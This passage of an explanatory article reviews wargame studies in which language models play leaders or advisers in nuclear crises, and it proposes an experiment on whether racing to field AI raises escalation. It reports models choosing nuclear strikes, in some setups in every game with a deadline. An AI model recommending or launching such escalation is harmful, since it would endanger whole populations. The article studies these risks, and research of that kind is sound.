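| Touchent | Choose the last move when a launch guarantees victory | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |

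Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The number of turns cannot explain why GPT-5.2 reached that level in every game with a deadline. The scenario, the scoring and the prospect of certain defeat probably all contributed.

The options a model is given also affect its answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Having to choose between cooperating and refusing had made the models seem more hostile to arms control than they were.

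Payne and Chupilkin had models act as leaders, while Touchent and Jensen and colleagues had them act as advisers. But no person could question or reject the advice, so it counted as final.

None of the choices in these games had real consequences. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Those refusals are a form of restraint that the launch rates don't measure. Human players also know that nobody will die, but they can imagine the fear a real crisis would cause. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack anything equivalent.

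Repeated tests can show how often a particular version of a model gives a certain answer, and which changes to the prompt alter that answer. The results help an armed force choose a model if the tests use the same prompts, documents and software that its staff will use.

### Whether a staff would follow the advice

A model's advice affects a crisis only if it changes what people do. Suppose that in 10 per cent of crises a model recommends a strike when the staff would otherwise have held back, and the staff follow that advice one time in five. The model then adds strikes in 2 per cent of crises. If its advice also leads the staff to call off strikes in another 3 per cent, it reduces the number of strikes overall. The tests of models alone do not measure how often people follow the advice or what they would have done without it.

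Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how people respond to such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and gave some of them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was strongest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most.

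The participants were members of the public, so the experiment cannot show how often trained officers would accept bad advice. But it suggests that a short introduction to AI could do harm if it gives staff confidence without teaching them how a model fails. This risk is greater when a military deploys a new model every few months.

Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI have slowed its adoption in critical American military systems. A race could weaken that caution if officers took a new model's arrival as proof that it was ready.

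### An experiment that would isolate racing

None of these studies shows whether a race to field AI makes escalation more likely. Payne put pressure on the models with deadlines rather than a race. Participants in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han did race, but they did not then have to manage a military crisis.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a simple game in which every model either attacks or does nothing in each period, and the first attack ends the game. Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Fewer games ended in war when the models could communicate (42.5 per cent) than when they could not. Because the researchers changed the rules separately, the causes are easier to identify than in Payne's games. A researcher could extend this game by adding a choice between testing a weapon for longer and fielding it at once.

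A full experiment would need people, and it could have two stages. In the first, teams of officers would decide how long to test an AI system that warns of attacks and recommends responses. The researchers would randomly give each team one of three situations:

- A rival will field a similar system in six months.
- A budget rule requires a decision within six months, but no rival is building such a system.
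- There is no rival system and no deadline.

Comparing the first two situations would separate the effect of rivalry from that of time pressure. The outcome measured would be how much testing each team chose.

In the second stage, the researchers would randomly give each team either a well-tested system or a poorly tested one with more faults, regardless of what the team had chosen. Without random assignment, bold teams might both test less and fight more, which would make poor testing seem more dangerous than it is. Every team would then face the same crisis, including a false warning, with the same forces, options and scoring. The researchers would record whether each team checked the warning and whether it used force. Some teams would have no AI system, to show what people do without one.

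Suppose rivalry cut the share of teams that tested fully from 80 to 50 per cent, and a poorly tested system raised the share that used force from 20 to 30 per cent. The effect of racing through reduced testing would be:

**0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points**

Rivalry might also make teams more aggressive directly. The researchers could measure that by comparing teams that had the same system but different situations.

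The main obstacle is recruiting enough players. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent in the use of force, researchers would need about 290 teams in each of the two groups. At four people per team, that is 2,320 players, four times as many as in Schneider's cyber games. Language models could play trial versions to help researchers find confusing prompts and missing options before recruiting the officers.
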